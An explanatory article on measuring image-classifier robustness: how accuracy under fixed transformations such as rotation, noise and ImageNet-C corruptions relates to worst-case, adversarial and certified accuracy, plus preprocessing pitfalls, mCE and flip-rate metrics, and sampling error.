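# Testing image classifiers on fixed transformations, compared with adversarial and certified robustness

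## What is measured when a classifier is tested on altered images?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers fit it to a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set, and score it on others that they kept out of training, the test set. Three public collections dominate this research: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice of label is right. Researchers call this share "clean accuracy" when the test images are unaltered, and *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares ordinary classifiers with attack-resistant ones, still uses it as the baseline.

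High accuracy on clean images doesn't show how well a classifier will do when the camera is tilted or the lens fogs up. Testers can measure this without retraining the classifier by altering the test images and scoring it again. Often they choose the alteration beforehand, such as a 10° rotation of every image. Sometimes they search for an alteration that makes this particular classifier fail on each image, which is called an "adversarial" test. For some classifiers, they can also prove that no alteration in a whole family changes the answer. All three methods produce a percentage of test images, so their results are easy to confuse.

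### Transformations, and the labels that survive them

A transformation T_t takes an image x and returns an altered image T_t(x). The parameter t sets the amount of alteration, such as an angle in degrees, a shift in pixels or a noise level. A transformation set S contains all the values of t under consideration, such as every angle between −30° and 30°. A fixed transformation uses one value of t, chosen before testing and without looking at the classifier.

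Noise and weather effects have random patterns even at a set strength, so the patterns must be fixed too. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave each image its own fog pattern, for example, and published the altered images so that every classifier is tested on the same ones.

Testers score an altered image against the original's label, because nobody relabels the altered images by hand. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explicitly assume that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. That is hard to dispute for a cat tilted by 10°, but a handwritten 6 turned by 180° is a 9, and enough noise leaves nothing to recognise. In such cases the test counts a sensible answer as an error. The correct label also depends on the task.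 Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen, which a classifier should still label "phone" but a defect detector should flag. The assumption therefore limits how large S may sensibly be, and every accuracy defined below depends on it.

The set of altered images that researchers have studied most is the norm ball, which contains all images x + δ in which the added pattern δ has size at most ε, or ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5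 for CIFAR-10. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

These radii are small so that the true label should stay the same for every image in the ball. The ball is still a vast set. A rotation varies only in its angle, while an ℓ∞ ball lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image vary independently.

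### Five accuracies from one grid

All the scores are computed from one grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each transformation and a column for each of the n test images. The entry c(i, t) is 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly after transformation t, and 0 otherwise.

**Transformed accuracy** is the average along one row:

A(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(i, t)

**Average-case accuracy** is the average of A(t) over the rows, whether the values of t come from a list or are drawn at random. RobustBench scores its corruption leaderboards this way, averaging over corruption types and severity levels.

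Averaging down a column instead gives the **per-image success rate**, which belongs to one image and so is not itself an accuracy:

s(i) = the probability, over random t, that c(i, t) = 1

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define this quantity for random changes inside a norm ball and call it probabilistic robustness. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) had the idea earlier, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They objected that when formal verification finds a possible failure, it shows only that the network is not verifiable, and they estimated the probability of failure instead. Averaging s(i) over all the images gives the average-case accuracy again, because the order of the two averages does not matter. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) averages over images and random changes together to get its overall measure.

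**Worst-case accuracy** gives an image credit only if its whole column consists of ones:

W(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ the minimum of c(i, t) over all t in S ]

Croce and colleagues call this robust accuracy. For a norm ball, the grid has infinitely many rows, so it can't be filled in. They also note that computing W exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method avoids running times that grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. In practice, researchers use two substitutes for W.

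The first is **accuracy under attack**. An attack is an algorithm that searches S, separately for each image, for a t that makes the classifier fail. The score is the share of images for which it finds none. Any failure it finds is conclusive, but it can miss failures that exist, so the score can be far too high. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports that a better search reduced an ImageNet defence's score from 75% in the original evaluation to 0%. Papers often label accuracy under attack "robust accuracy", so it is worth checking which of the two a reported number is.

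The second substitute, **certified accuracy**, is the share of images for which someone has proved that the whole column consists of ones. Many proof methods are conservative and, as Cohen and colleagues explain, may fail to certify an image even when no harmful change exists. Such an image scores zero.

### The ordering

Suppose a tester publishes a table of transformed accuracies for a finite list L of transformations, all of them members of S. Then:

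certified accuracy ≤ W(S) ≤ W(L) ≤ lowest row of the table ≤ mean of the rows

Each step follows from counting images. An image with a valid proof is classified correctly under everything in S, so it is counted in W(S). Because L is part of S, every image counted in W(S) is also counted in W(L). An image counted in W(L) is classified correctly in every row, so no row can have fewer correct images than are counted in W(L). The lowest of several numbers cannot exceed their mean.

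In this chain, accuracy under attack is guaranteed only to be at or above W(S), and how far above depends on the search. If the attack tries at least everything in L on each image, accuracy is at most W(L). Trying only the list is itself a crude attack, and it gives exactly W(L). A weak attack that skips the list can leave accuracy above the mean of the rows.

Clean accuracy is at least W(S) whenever S includes leaving the image unchanged. It can be higher or lower than the accuracy in a single row of the table, because an alteration such as higher contrast may improve accuracy.

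Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, report part of this chain, including the true worst-case value. For every test image, they found either a harmful change to the image or a proof that none exists, using small MNIST classifiers. The table converts their error rates into accuracies. Each row shows a separate network of 4,804 units, trained to resist changes of the radius shown, so the comparison is between accuracies in the same row.

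| ℓ∞ radius | Clean | Under a standard attack | Worst-case (exact) | Certified by an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The attack and the earlier certificate bound the true value to within two percentage points at radius 0.1, but leave a gap of 23 points at radius 0.4. At the larger radius, the attack missed a harmful change for nearly 10% of the test images, and the earlier certificate failed to cover another 13.5% that were safe.

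The ordering holds along each line because all the numbers on it concern the same classifier, images and transformation set, and it is no longer guaranteed if any of these changes. For instance, Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for a smoothed classifier, which returns the label a base network gives most often across many noisy copies of the image. The proof does not cover the base network on its own, so 49% is not a lower bound on the base network's scores.

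Mismatched sets cause the same problem. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 includes a change of 127 brightness steps to a single pixel value, which lies outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255. That ℓ∞ ball includes a change of four steps to every value, which in a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 6. Neither ball contains the other, so worst-case accuracy on one does not bound worst-case accuracy on the other. A 10° rotation will normally lie outside both balls.

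### Ten images and five angles

An example with two imaginary classifiers, A and B, shows how much the table and the worst case can differ. Each classifier is tested on ten images, numbered 1 to 10, at five angles.

| Angle | Images A gets wrong | Images B gets wrong | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 80% | 80% |
| −15° | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 0° | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 80% | 80% |
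| 15° | 7, 8 | 1, 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 30° | 9, 10 | 1, 2 | 80% | 80% |

Classifiers A and B have identical accuracy columns but different worst-case accuracies. A misclassifies each image at one or more of the five listed angles, so its worst-case accuracy is 0%, and testing the angles in between cannot raise it. B's worst-case accuracy over the five listed angles is 80%. Over the full range from −30° to 30° it might be lower, since B could misclassify more images at an untested angle such as 7°.

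The row error rates give a weak lower bound on W(L). The number of images that fail in at least one row cannot exceed the total number of errors across all rows, so W(L) is at least 100% minus the sum of the row error rates. Five rows with 1% errors each guarantee a W(L) of at least 95%, while five rows with 20% errors each give a bound of zero. For a benchmark with 75 rows, the bound exceeds zero only if the average error rate is below 1/75, or about 1.33%. A tester who keeps the full grid, and not only the row totals, can compute W(L) directly.

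A and B also differ in their per-image success rates. A has a success rate of 80% on all ten images, while B has 100% on eight and 0% on two. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a criterion between the average and the worst case, which counts an image as handled if the probability of error under a random change is no more than some tolerance ρ. Which classifier looks better depends on ρ. With ρ at 25%, A handles all ten images and B handles eight, but with ρ at 10%, A handles none and B still handles eight.

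Even a tolerance of zero is slightly less strict than the worst case. A random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on one exact angle, so an image that fails only at 17.3° has a success rate of 100% but still counts as a failure in W(S). Robey and colleagues make the same point in terms of measure theory.

### One change for each image, or one for all

Classifier A has 80% accuracy in its lowest row but 0% worst-case accuracy because the two figures average over images at different stages. The lowest row is found by averaging over images for each transformation and then picking the transformation with the lowest average, so all the images share one change. For worst-case accuracy, the worst transformation is picked separately for each image before averaging.

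It is easy to write down one and mean the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich print adversarial robustness as

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

where f is the classifier, y the correct label, b a small budget and P the probability over test images. The minimum stands outside the probability. Read literally, the formula asks for a single pattern δ, added to every image alike, that does the most damage overall. That is the lowest row of a table with infinitely many rows. Their description of the changes as tailored to the classifier would fit either reading, but they present the formula as a popular notion of adversarial robustness, and the usual definition lets δ differ from image to image, with the minimum inside.

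A fixed transformation, read literally, is the same change applied to every image, which researchers study as a universal adversarial perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the search for one fixed pattern that changes a classifier's answer on most images. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove that an attacker who picks a change for each image does at least as much damage as one who must use the same change throughout, because the first attacker can always choose that same change.

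Their experiments also suggest how large the difference can be. They tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and had undergone adversarial training (training on inputs altered to make the current model fail). They tried to make it output a different, chosen scene. Changes fitted to each image succeeded at a size of 11 brightness steps, while the smallest successful shared pattern they found had a size of 62.5 steps.

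The right order depends on how the change arises. A semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, an attack that Mummadi and colleagues discuss, adds the same pattern to every frame. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that the per-image standard is too strict for such attackers, who cannot compute a new change for each picture in real time. Someone who edits a file before uploading it has time to compute a change for that image. A proof that covers every change to each image separately also covers the sticker, provided its pattern lies within the set of allowed changes. But good accuracy under the worst sticker guarantees little when each image can be altered differently.

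## How is a fixed-transformation test built and scored?

Each row of the grid takes one pass over the test set. The tester freezes the classifier, checks that it reaches its published accuracy on unaltered images, applies one alteration to every image and counts the correct answers. The tester repeats this for each alteration on the list to complete the grid, and can then summarise the results in one number. Anyone who can run the classifier can do this, but two teams following these steps with the same network can get results tens of points apart, mostly because their software handles images differently.

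### Freezing the classifier and checking its clean accuracy

The tester has to freeze more than the classifier's learned weights. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. If the software recomputes those averages on the test images, the network adapts to the alteration. The Bethge Lab, a vision research group, did this deliberately with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the usual baseline in this field, and improved its score on the ImageNet-C benchmark from 76.7% to 62.2% (lower is better). The method is legitimate, but the result no longer describes a fixed classifier. A tester who forgets to switch the layers out of training mode can get a similar effect by accident.

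The clean accuracy shows whether the rest of the setup is right. An ImageNet photograph usually reaches the network in four steps: the software decodes the JPEG file, shrinks the image to about 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224 pixels and rescales the pixel values. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) varied the decoding and the shrinking while keeping the trained networks fixed. ResNet-50's accuracy differed by less than 0.03 points among three common decoders, but was about 0.7 points higher with a fourth, NVIDIA's DALI. Across six resizing methods, its accuracy ranged from 76.7% to 78.0%. The network had trained on images resized with one of these methods, yet three of the other five gave higher accuracy, so a mismatch doesn't always lower accuracy.

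Some of these differences are hard to notice. *TensorFlow*, a machine-learning library, decodes JPEG files with either a fast or an accurate version of the same calculation, and *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes that the default varies between systems. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) used common software libraries to shrink 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels in one to five steps, and found that the predicted labels changed with the number of steps. If the clean accuracy differs from the published figure by a percentage point, the tester should find out why before altering any images.

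### Where the alteration enters

The order in which a tester resizes and alters an image can change how strong the alteration is. Suppose a tester adds independent noise to every pixel of a large photograph and then shrinks it by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. Each new pixel averages 16 noise values, so the standard deviation of the noise falls to a quarter. Noise added after the shrinking keeps its full strength. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) covers models trained on 64 × 64 images. It uses a version of ImageNet-C made at that size because shrinking the full-size files could have altered the corruptions.

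Well-run projects have made mistakes in resizing and cropping test images. The files in ImageNet-C are already 224 pixels wide, but until May 2022 RobustBench's code enlarged them to 256 pixels and then cropped them back to 224, which removed 23% of each picture. Dropping this step swapped the top two entries on the leaderboard. TensorFlow also corrected the order of cropping and resizing in its copy of the dataset.

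### Rotation, interpolation and empty corners

After a rotation, most of the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the software has to estimate their values. Bilinear interpolation, a common choice, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which blurs fine detail. In an extreme case, shifting a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by half a pixel turns it uniformly grey. A rotation test therefore also blurs the images slightly, except at multiples of 90°.

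Rotating a square photograph inside its own frame also leaves gaps, which take up 7% of the frame at 10° and 15% at 30°. Many testers fill the gaps with black, as in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019). A classifier might then fail because of the black triangles or the missing corners rather than the tilt. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports a test in which each image was given a black border before rotation, so that no part of the original left the frame. Accuracy still fell, so the missing corners do not explain the loss.

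Another solution is to crop the rotated picture to the largest upright rectangle that fits inside it, as *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) does. This removes the black areas, but objects look larger once the crop is resized for the network. For a square picture turned by an angle θ of up to 90°, the crop's side is 1/(cos θ + sin θ) times the original. That is 86% at 10° and 73% at 30°, which makes objects look 16% and 37% larger. A fair comparison would give the upright photograph the same crop.

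*TSS* (2020), a method for proving robustness, instead blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. The pixels used to fill the corners after rotation therefore make no difference, and 79% of the frame stays visible at every angle. However, the classifier can't use the corners, even in upright pictures.

Woehrer also found a side effect that cropping can't remove. JPEG compresses pictures in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid that turns with the picture. Some networks trained to estimate the angle of rotation learned to infer it from the grid. Saving each rotated picture as a new JPEG suppressed this clue. The angle is of little use for recognising objects, but the finding shows that rotating a file doesn't produce quite the same image as tilting the camera.

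### Noise units, clipping and stored files

Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel value, and the curve's standard deviation σ sets the strength. The effect of a given σ depends on the scale of the pixel values. YAMLE, a software library with code adapted from ImageNet-C, uses σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for the five severities, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The strongest setting is a standard deviation of about 97 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. But most ImageNet classifiers take pixel values that the software has already divided by about 0.225. If noise with σ = 0.38 is added after that division, its standard deviation is 0.086 on the original scale, close to the 0.08 of the weakest severity.

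The same severity number also represents different corruption strengths on different datasets. For 32-pixel images such as CIFAR-10's, the same code uses σ from 0.04 to 0.10, so severity 5 there has less noise per pixel than severity 2 on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of their paper, reported that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

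Noise can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the code clips them to the nearest limit. Clipping changes the average brightness as well as the graininess. At σ = 0.38, half of the values in a black area fall below zero. Clipping raises them to zero, which brings the area's average brightness to about 0.15. White areas darken by the same amount, so strong clipped noise also reduces contrast.

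The file format can matter even more. ImageNet-C images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so each has some compression damage besides its named corruption. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, another ImageNet network, with Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the stored files. They attributed the gap to compression artefacts that people can hardly see. The noise training raised average accuracy over the five severities from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the stored files.

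The choice between transforming images in memory and using stored files can also reverse a ranking. At the mildest contrast severity, the ordinary Inception v3 beat the noise-trained one by 1.7 points on images transformed in memory but lost to it by 1.4 points on the stored files.

In the instructions for their code, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer testing on the stored images so that results are comparable. Those images are compressed, so a row labelled "Gaussian noise" measures the effect of noise plus compression. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) avoids choosing between stored and regenerated images by including most corruptions in both forms. Anyone who regenerates the images also needs matching software, since the original code requires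 specific versions of six libraries, according to Ecosyste.ms. YAMLE replaces one of these libraries with its own version of motion blur, so its motion-blurred images can differ from the originals with the same name and severity.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which researchers use as a test set. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each, giving 75 altered copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. Researchers still use the benchmark in 2026, although it separates the strongest recent models less well than it did those of 2019.

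The table lists the corruptions with two results from the 2019 paper. The fourth column gives AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet, a network from 2012, is the baseline. The last column gives ResNet-50's corruption error, which is its error as a percentage of AlexNet's.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
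| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6% | 80% |
| Noise | Shot noise | Grain from the particle nature of light | 89.4% | 82% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Stray pixels from bit errors | 92.3% | 83% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | 82.0% | 75% |
| Blur | Glass blur | Frosted glass | 82.6% | 89% |
| Blur | Motion blur | A quickly moving camera | 78.6% | 78% |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | 79.8% | 80% |
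| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% | 78% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% | 75% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9% | 66% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5% | 57% |
| Digital | Contrast | Different lighting conditions | 85.3% | 71% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Small regions stretched or squeezed | 64.6% | 85% |
| Digital | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution image | 71.8% | 77% |
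| Digital | JPEG compression | Heavy file compression | 60.7% | 77% |

The range of severities is wide. In YAMLE's code, the contrast corruption keeps 40% of the original contrast at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5. Some images at the highest severities may no longer match their labels. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses part of ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

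Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well classifiers handle corruptions that were not in their training data, so in the 2018 version of their paper they forbid training on any of the benchmark's 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discourage it instead and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Both versions provide four extra corruptions for tuning a method before the test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Researchers may also train with ordinary cropping and mirroring, and with other distortions such as uniform noise.

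The rule is hard to apply strictly, because corruptions resemble one another. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall score, since one of their networks had trained on it. But they kept shot noise in the score, even though the same training raised accuracy on it from 38.7% to 67.5% when the noise was applied in memory.

### Corruption error and mCE

Let E(s, c) be the classifier's top-1 error rate at severity s of corruption c, and let E_A(s, c) be AlexNet's. The corruption error adds up each network's errors over the five severities and divides:

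CE(c) = [ Σₛ E(s, c) ] / [ Σₛ E_A(s, c) ]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE(c)

Researchers report both as percentages, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%. The mCE means that ResNet-50's errors are on average 76.7% as large as AlexNet's, though it is easy to misread as an error rate. Multiplying each ratio in the table by AlexNet's error gives ResNet-50's error, which is about 71% on Gaussian noise (0.80 × 88.6%) and about 32% on brightness (0.57 × 56.5%). Averaging all 15 products gives an error of about 61%, or an accuracy of about 39%. The *game of noise* code release lists an accuracy of 39.2% for the same network.

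Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also weights corruptions by those errors rather than by practical importance. Reducing the error on brightness by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.77 points, while the same reduction on impulse noise lowers its corruption error by only 1.08. Two classifiers can therefore have the same average accuracy but different mCEs. If one is 10 points better on brightness, the other is 10 points better on impulse noise, and they are equal on everything else, the first has an mCE about 0.5 points lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, which would turn mCE into the plain average error. Reporting the plain average beside mCE, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does, is sensible.

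Comparing scores from different setups can mislead, even when the scores use the same formula. One method on the ImageNet-C leaderboard that Ecosyste.ms reproduces has an mCE of 74.3%, 2.4 points lower than the standard ResNet-50. But the group behind the method measured an mCE of 80.6% for its own ResNet-50 without the method, so the improvement within that setup was 6.3 points.

### Relative mCE, and whether robustness improved

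A classifier can do better on corrupted images simply because it is better on all images. Relative mCE tries to remove this effect by measuring how much the error rises above the clean error:

Relative CE(c) = [ Σₛ (E(s, c) − E_clean) ] / [ Σₛ (E_A(s, c) − E_A,clean) ]

Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 47 points, from 23.9% to about 71%, and AlexNet's by 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%, a ratio of 104%. Averaging this ratio over all 15 corruptions gives ResNet-50 a relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, although ResNet-50's ordinary mCE is far better.

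Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, error on clean images fell by 19.6 percentage points and average error on corrupted images fell by about 18. Accuracy on corrupted images had improved roughly in step with accuracy on clean ones, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself has barely changed".

That conclusion depends on counting the losses in percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy drops from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, so it retains 37% of its clean accuracy. ResNet-50 drops from 76.1% to 39.2% and retains 52%, so robustness did improve by this measure. Relative mCE also favours weak classifiers, because a classifier that is wrong about nearly everything has little accuracy to lose. The score is therefore informative only alongside the clean error.

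The pattern also did not hold for every design of the time. DenseNet-121's clean error of 25.6% was slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but it had a lower mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%. The larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

### ImageNet-P and the flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when the image changes only slightly. The benchmark turns each ImageNet validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In the translation sequences, the image moves sideways by one pixel per frame. The benchmark uses ten such alterations, including rotation, scaling, brightness and noise.

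For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different labels:

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [ f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) ]

Here xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, j runs from 2 to n, and the square bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Noise frames have no natural order in time, so each is compared with the clean first frame of its sequence. Dividing the classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging the flip rates over the ten alterations gives the mean flip rate (mFR).

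ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate (mFR) of 58.0%. For translation, its flip rate is 44% of AlexNet's flip probability of 11.0%, so its prediction changes at about 4.8% of one-pixel steps. Over 30 steps, that is between one and two changes per picture on average. The prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller model in the same family, changes between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture is gradually rescaled.

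Flip probability doesn't depend on the true label, so a classifier that labels every picture "toucan" gets a perfect score of zero. If 3% of predicted labels flip between two frames, accuracy can change by at most 3 percentage points, because a prediction that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, must have flipped. But accuracy can stay level while many labels flip, if as many predictions become right as become wrong.

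Networks can rank differently on stability and accuracy. VGG-19 has a better mFR than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a worse mCE (88.9% against 84.7%).

### Sampling error and paired comparison

A test set is a sample, and another sample of similar photographs would give a slightly different score. If a classifier has accuracy p on n independently drawn images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

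At 76% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50,000) = 0.0019, or about 0.19 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.37 points either way. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error at the same accuracy would be 0.43 points.

Calculating the standard error correctly means treating each photograph's success rate across its 75 corrupted copies as one observation. The 3.75 million copies of the 50,000 photographs are not independent, because a photograph that is hard to classify tends to be hard in many of its copies. For ResNet-50's average success rate of 39.2%, the standard error can be as large as 0.22 points, while treating all the copies as independent would give 0.025 points.

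If two scores are treated as if they came from separate sets of photographs, the uncertainty in their difference includes the uncertainty in both scores. At about 77% accuracy on 50,000 images, this gives a standard error of 0.26 points for the difference. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 77.40% with one resizing method and 77.74% with another from the same software library. On this calculation, the 0.34-point gap is only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

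But both scores come from the same photographs, and most photographs get the same result both times. These cancel out, and only the images that are right with one method and wrong with the other carry information. Let b and c be the numbers of such images in each direction. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In the resizing example, b − c is 169 images. The paper does not give b + c, but if it were 1,500, or 3% of the test set, the standard error would be 0.08 points. The 0.34-point gap would then be more than four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The gap would exceed two standard errors as long as fewer than about 7,100 images changed between right and wrong.

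McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts. Published accuracies alone are not enough to calculate them, so a paired comparison requires the result for each image.

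## What does a table of transformed accuracies reveal?

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) tests four off-the-shelf classifiers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images under eight kinds of alteration. ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and compare the patches with one another. All four models are old by 2026 standards, but the paper includes every row for each of them, so its tables are useful for learning to read others.

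This selection gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. Noise levels are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Transformation | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Rotation by 5° | 75.5 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Rotation by 10° | 74.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| Rotation by 25° | 69.4 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| Rotation by 45° | 60.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
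| Rotation by 90° | 49.7 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| Mirror flip | 75.9 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 51.6 | 54.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Shift right by 2% of the width | 75.9 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Shift right by 25% | 71.2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Shift right by 50% | 46.8 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 50.7 |
| Shrinking to half size | 59.5 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| Enlarging 1.5 times | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
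| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 35.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 58.9 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 12.9 | 22.2 | 32.4 | 41.0 |
| Gaussian noise, 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 10.5 |

The clean scores of the two ResNets match the published ones to within 0.005 points. Maheshwari gives no published scores for the transformers, so a fault in their preprocessing would be harder to spot.

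### Slopes

ResNet-50 loses 1.6 points of accuracy at 10°, 6.7 at 25° and 15.3 at 45°, so the loss grows faster than the angle. The loss per degree is 0.12 points between 0° and 5°, 0.34 between 10° and 25°, and 0.43 between 25° and 45°. Extrapolating linearly from the 10° result alone would predict a loss of 7.2 points at 45°, less than half the actual loss.

If each photograph has a limiting angle beyond which the network always misclassifies it, then the drop in accuracy between two angles is the share of photographs whose limits lie between them. Under this assumption, few limits lie below 10°. The row averages can't confirm the assumption, because they don't show whether a photograph misclassified at one angle is also misclassified at larger angles.

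Between 45° and 90°, the drop in accuracy slows to an average of 0.25 points per degree. Maheshwari tested no angle in between, so the decline may not be smooth. A quarter turn maps pixels exactly onto pixels and turns vertical edges into horizontal ones, so accuracy could well be lower at 60° than at 90°.

The curve's shape also varies between studies. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy falls roughly linearly from 0° to 20° for all the networks it tests.

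### Training habits and missing pixels

Mirroring images lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points, while flipping them upside down lowers it by 24.6. Both flips keep every pixel and need no interpolation, so lost information can't explain the difference. Standard ImageNet training could explain it, since it mirrors pictures at random but never flips them upside down. A simpler possible explanation is that mirrored scenes are common in the world (dogs face both ways) and upside-down ones are rare. Separating the two explanations would require testing a network trained without mirroring.

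The scaling results are also consistent with how the networks were trained. Enlarging a picture 1.5 times pushes 56% of it out of the frame, yet ResNet-50 loses only 4.8 points of accuracy. Shrinking it to half size keeps the whole scene, at a quarter of the pixels, but lowers accuracy by 16.6 points. Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that networks usually train on crops of random size and position, resized to the same dimensions. This training therefore includes close-ups but not small pictures in large empty frames.

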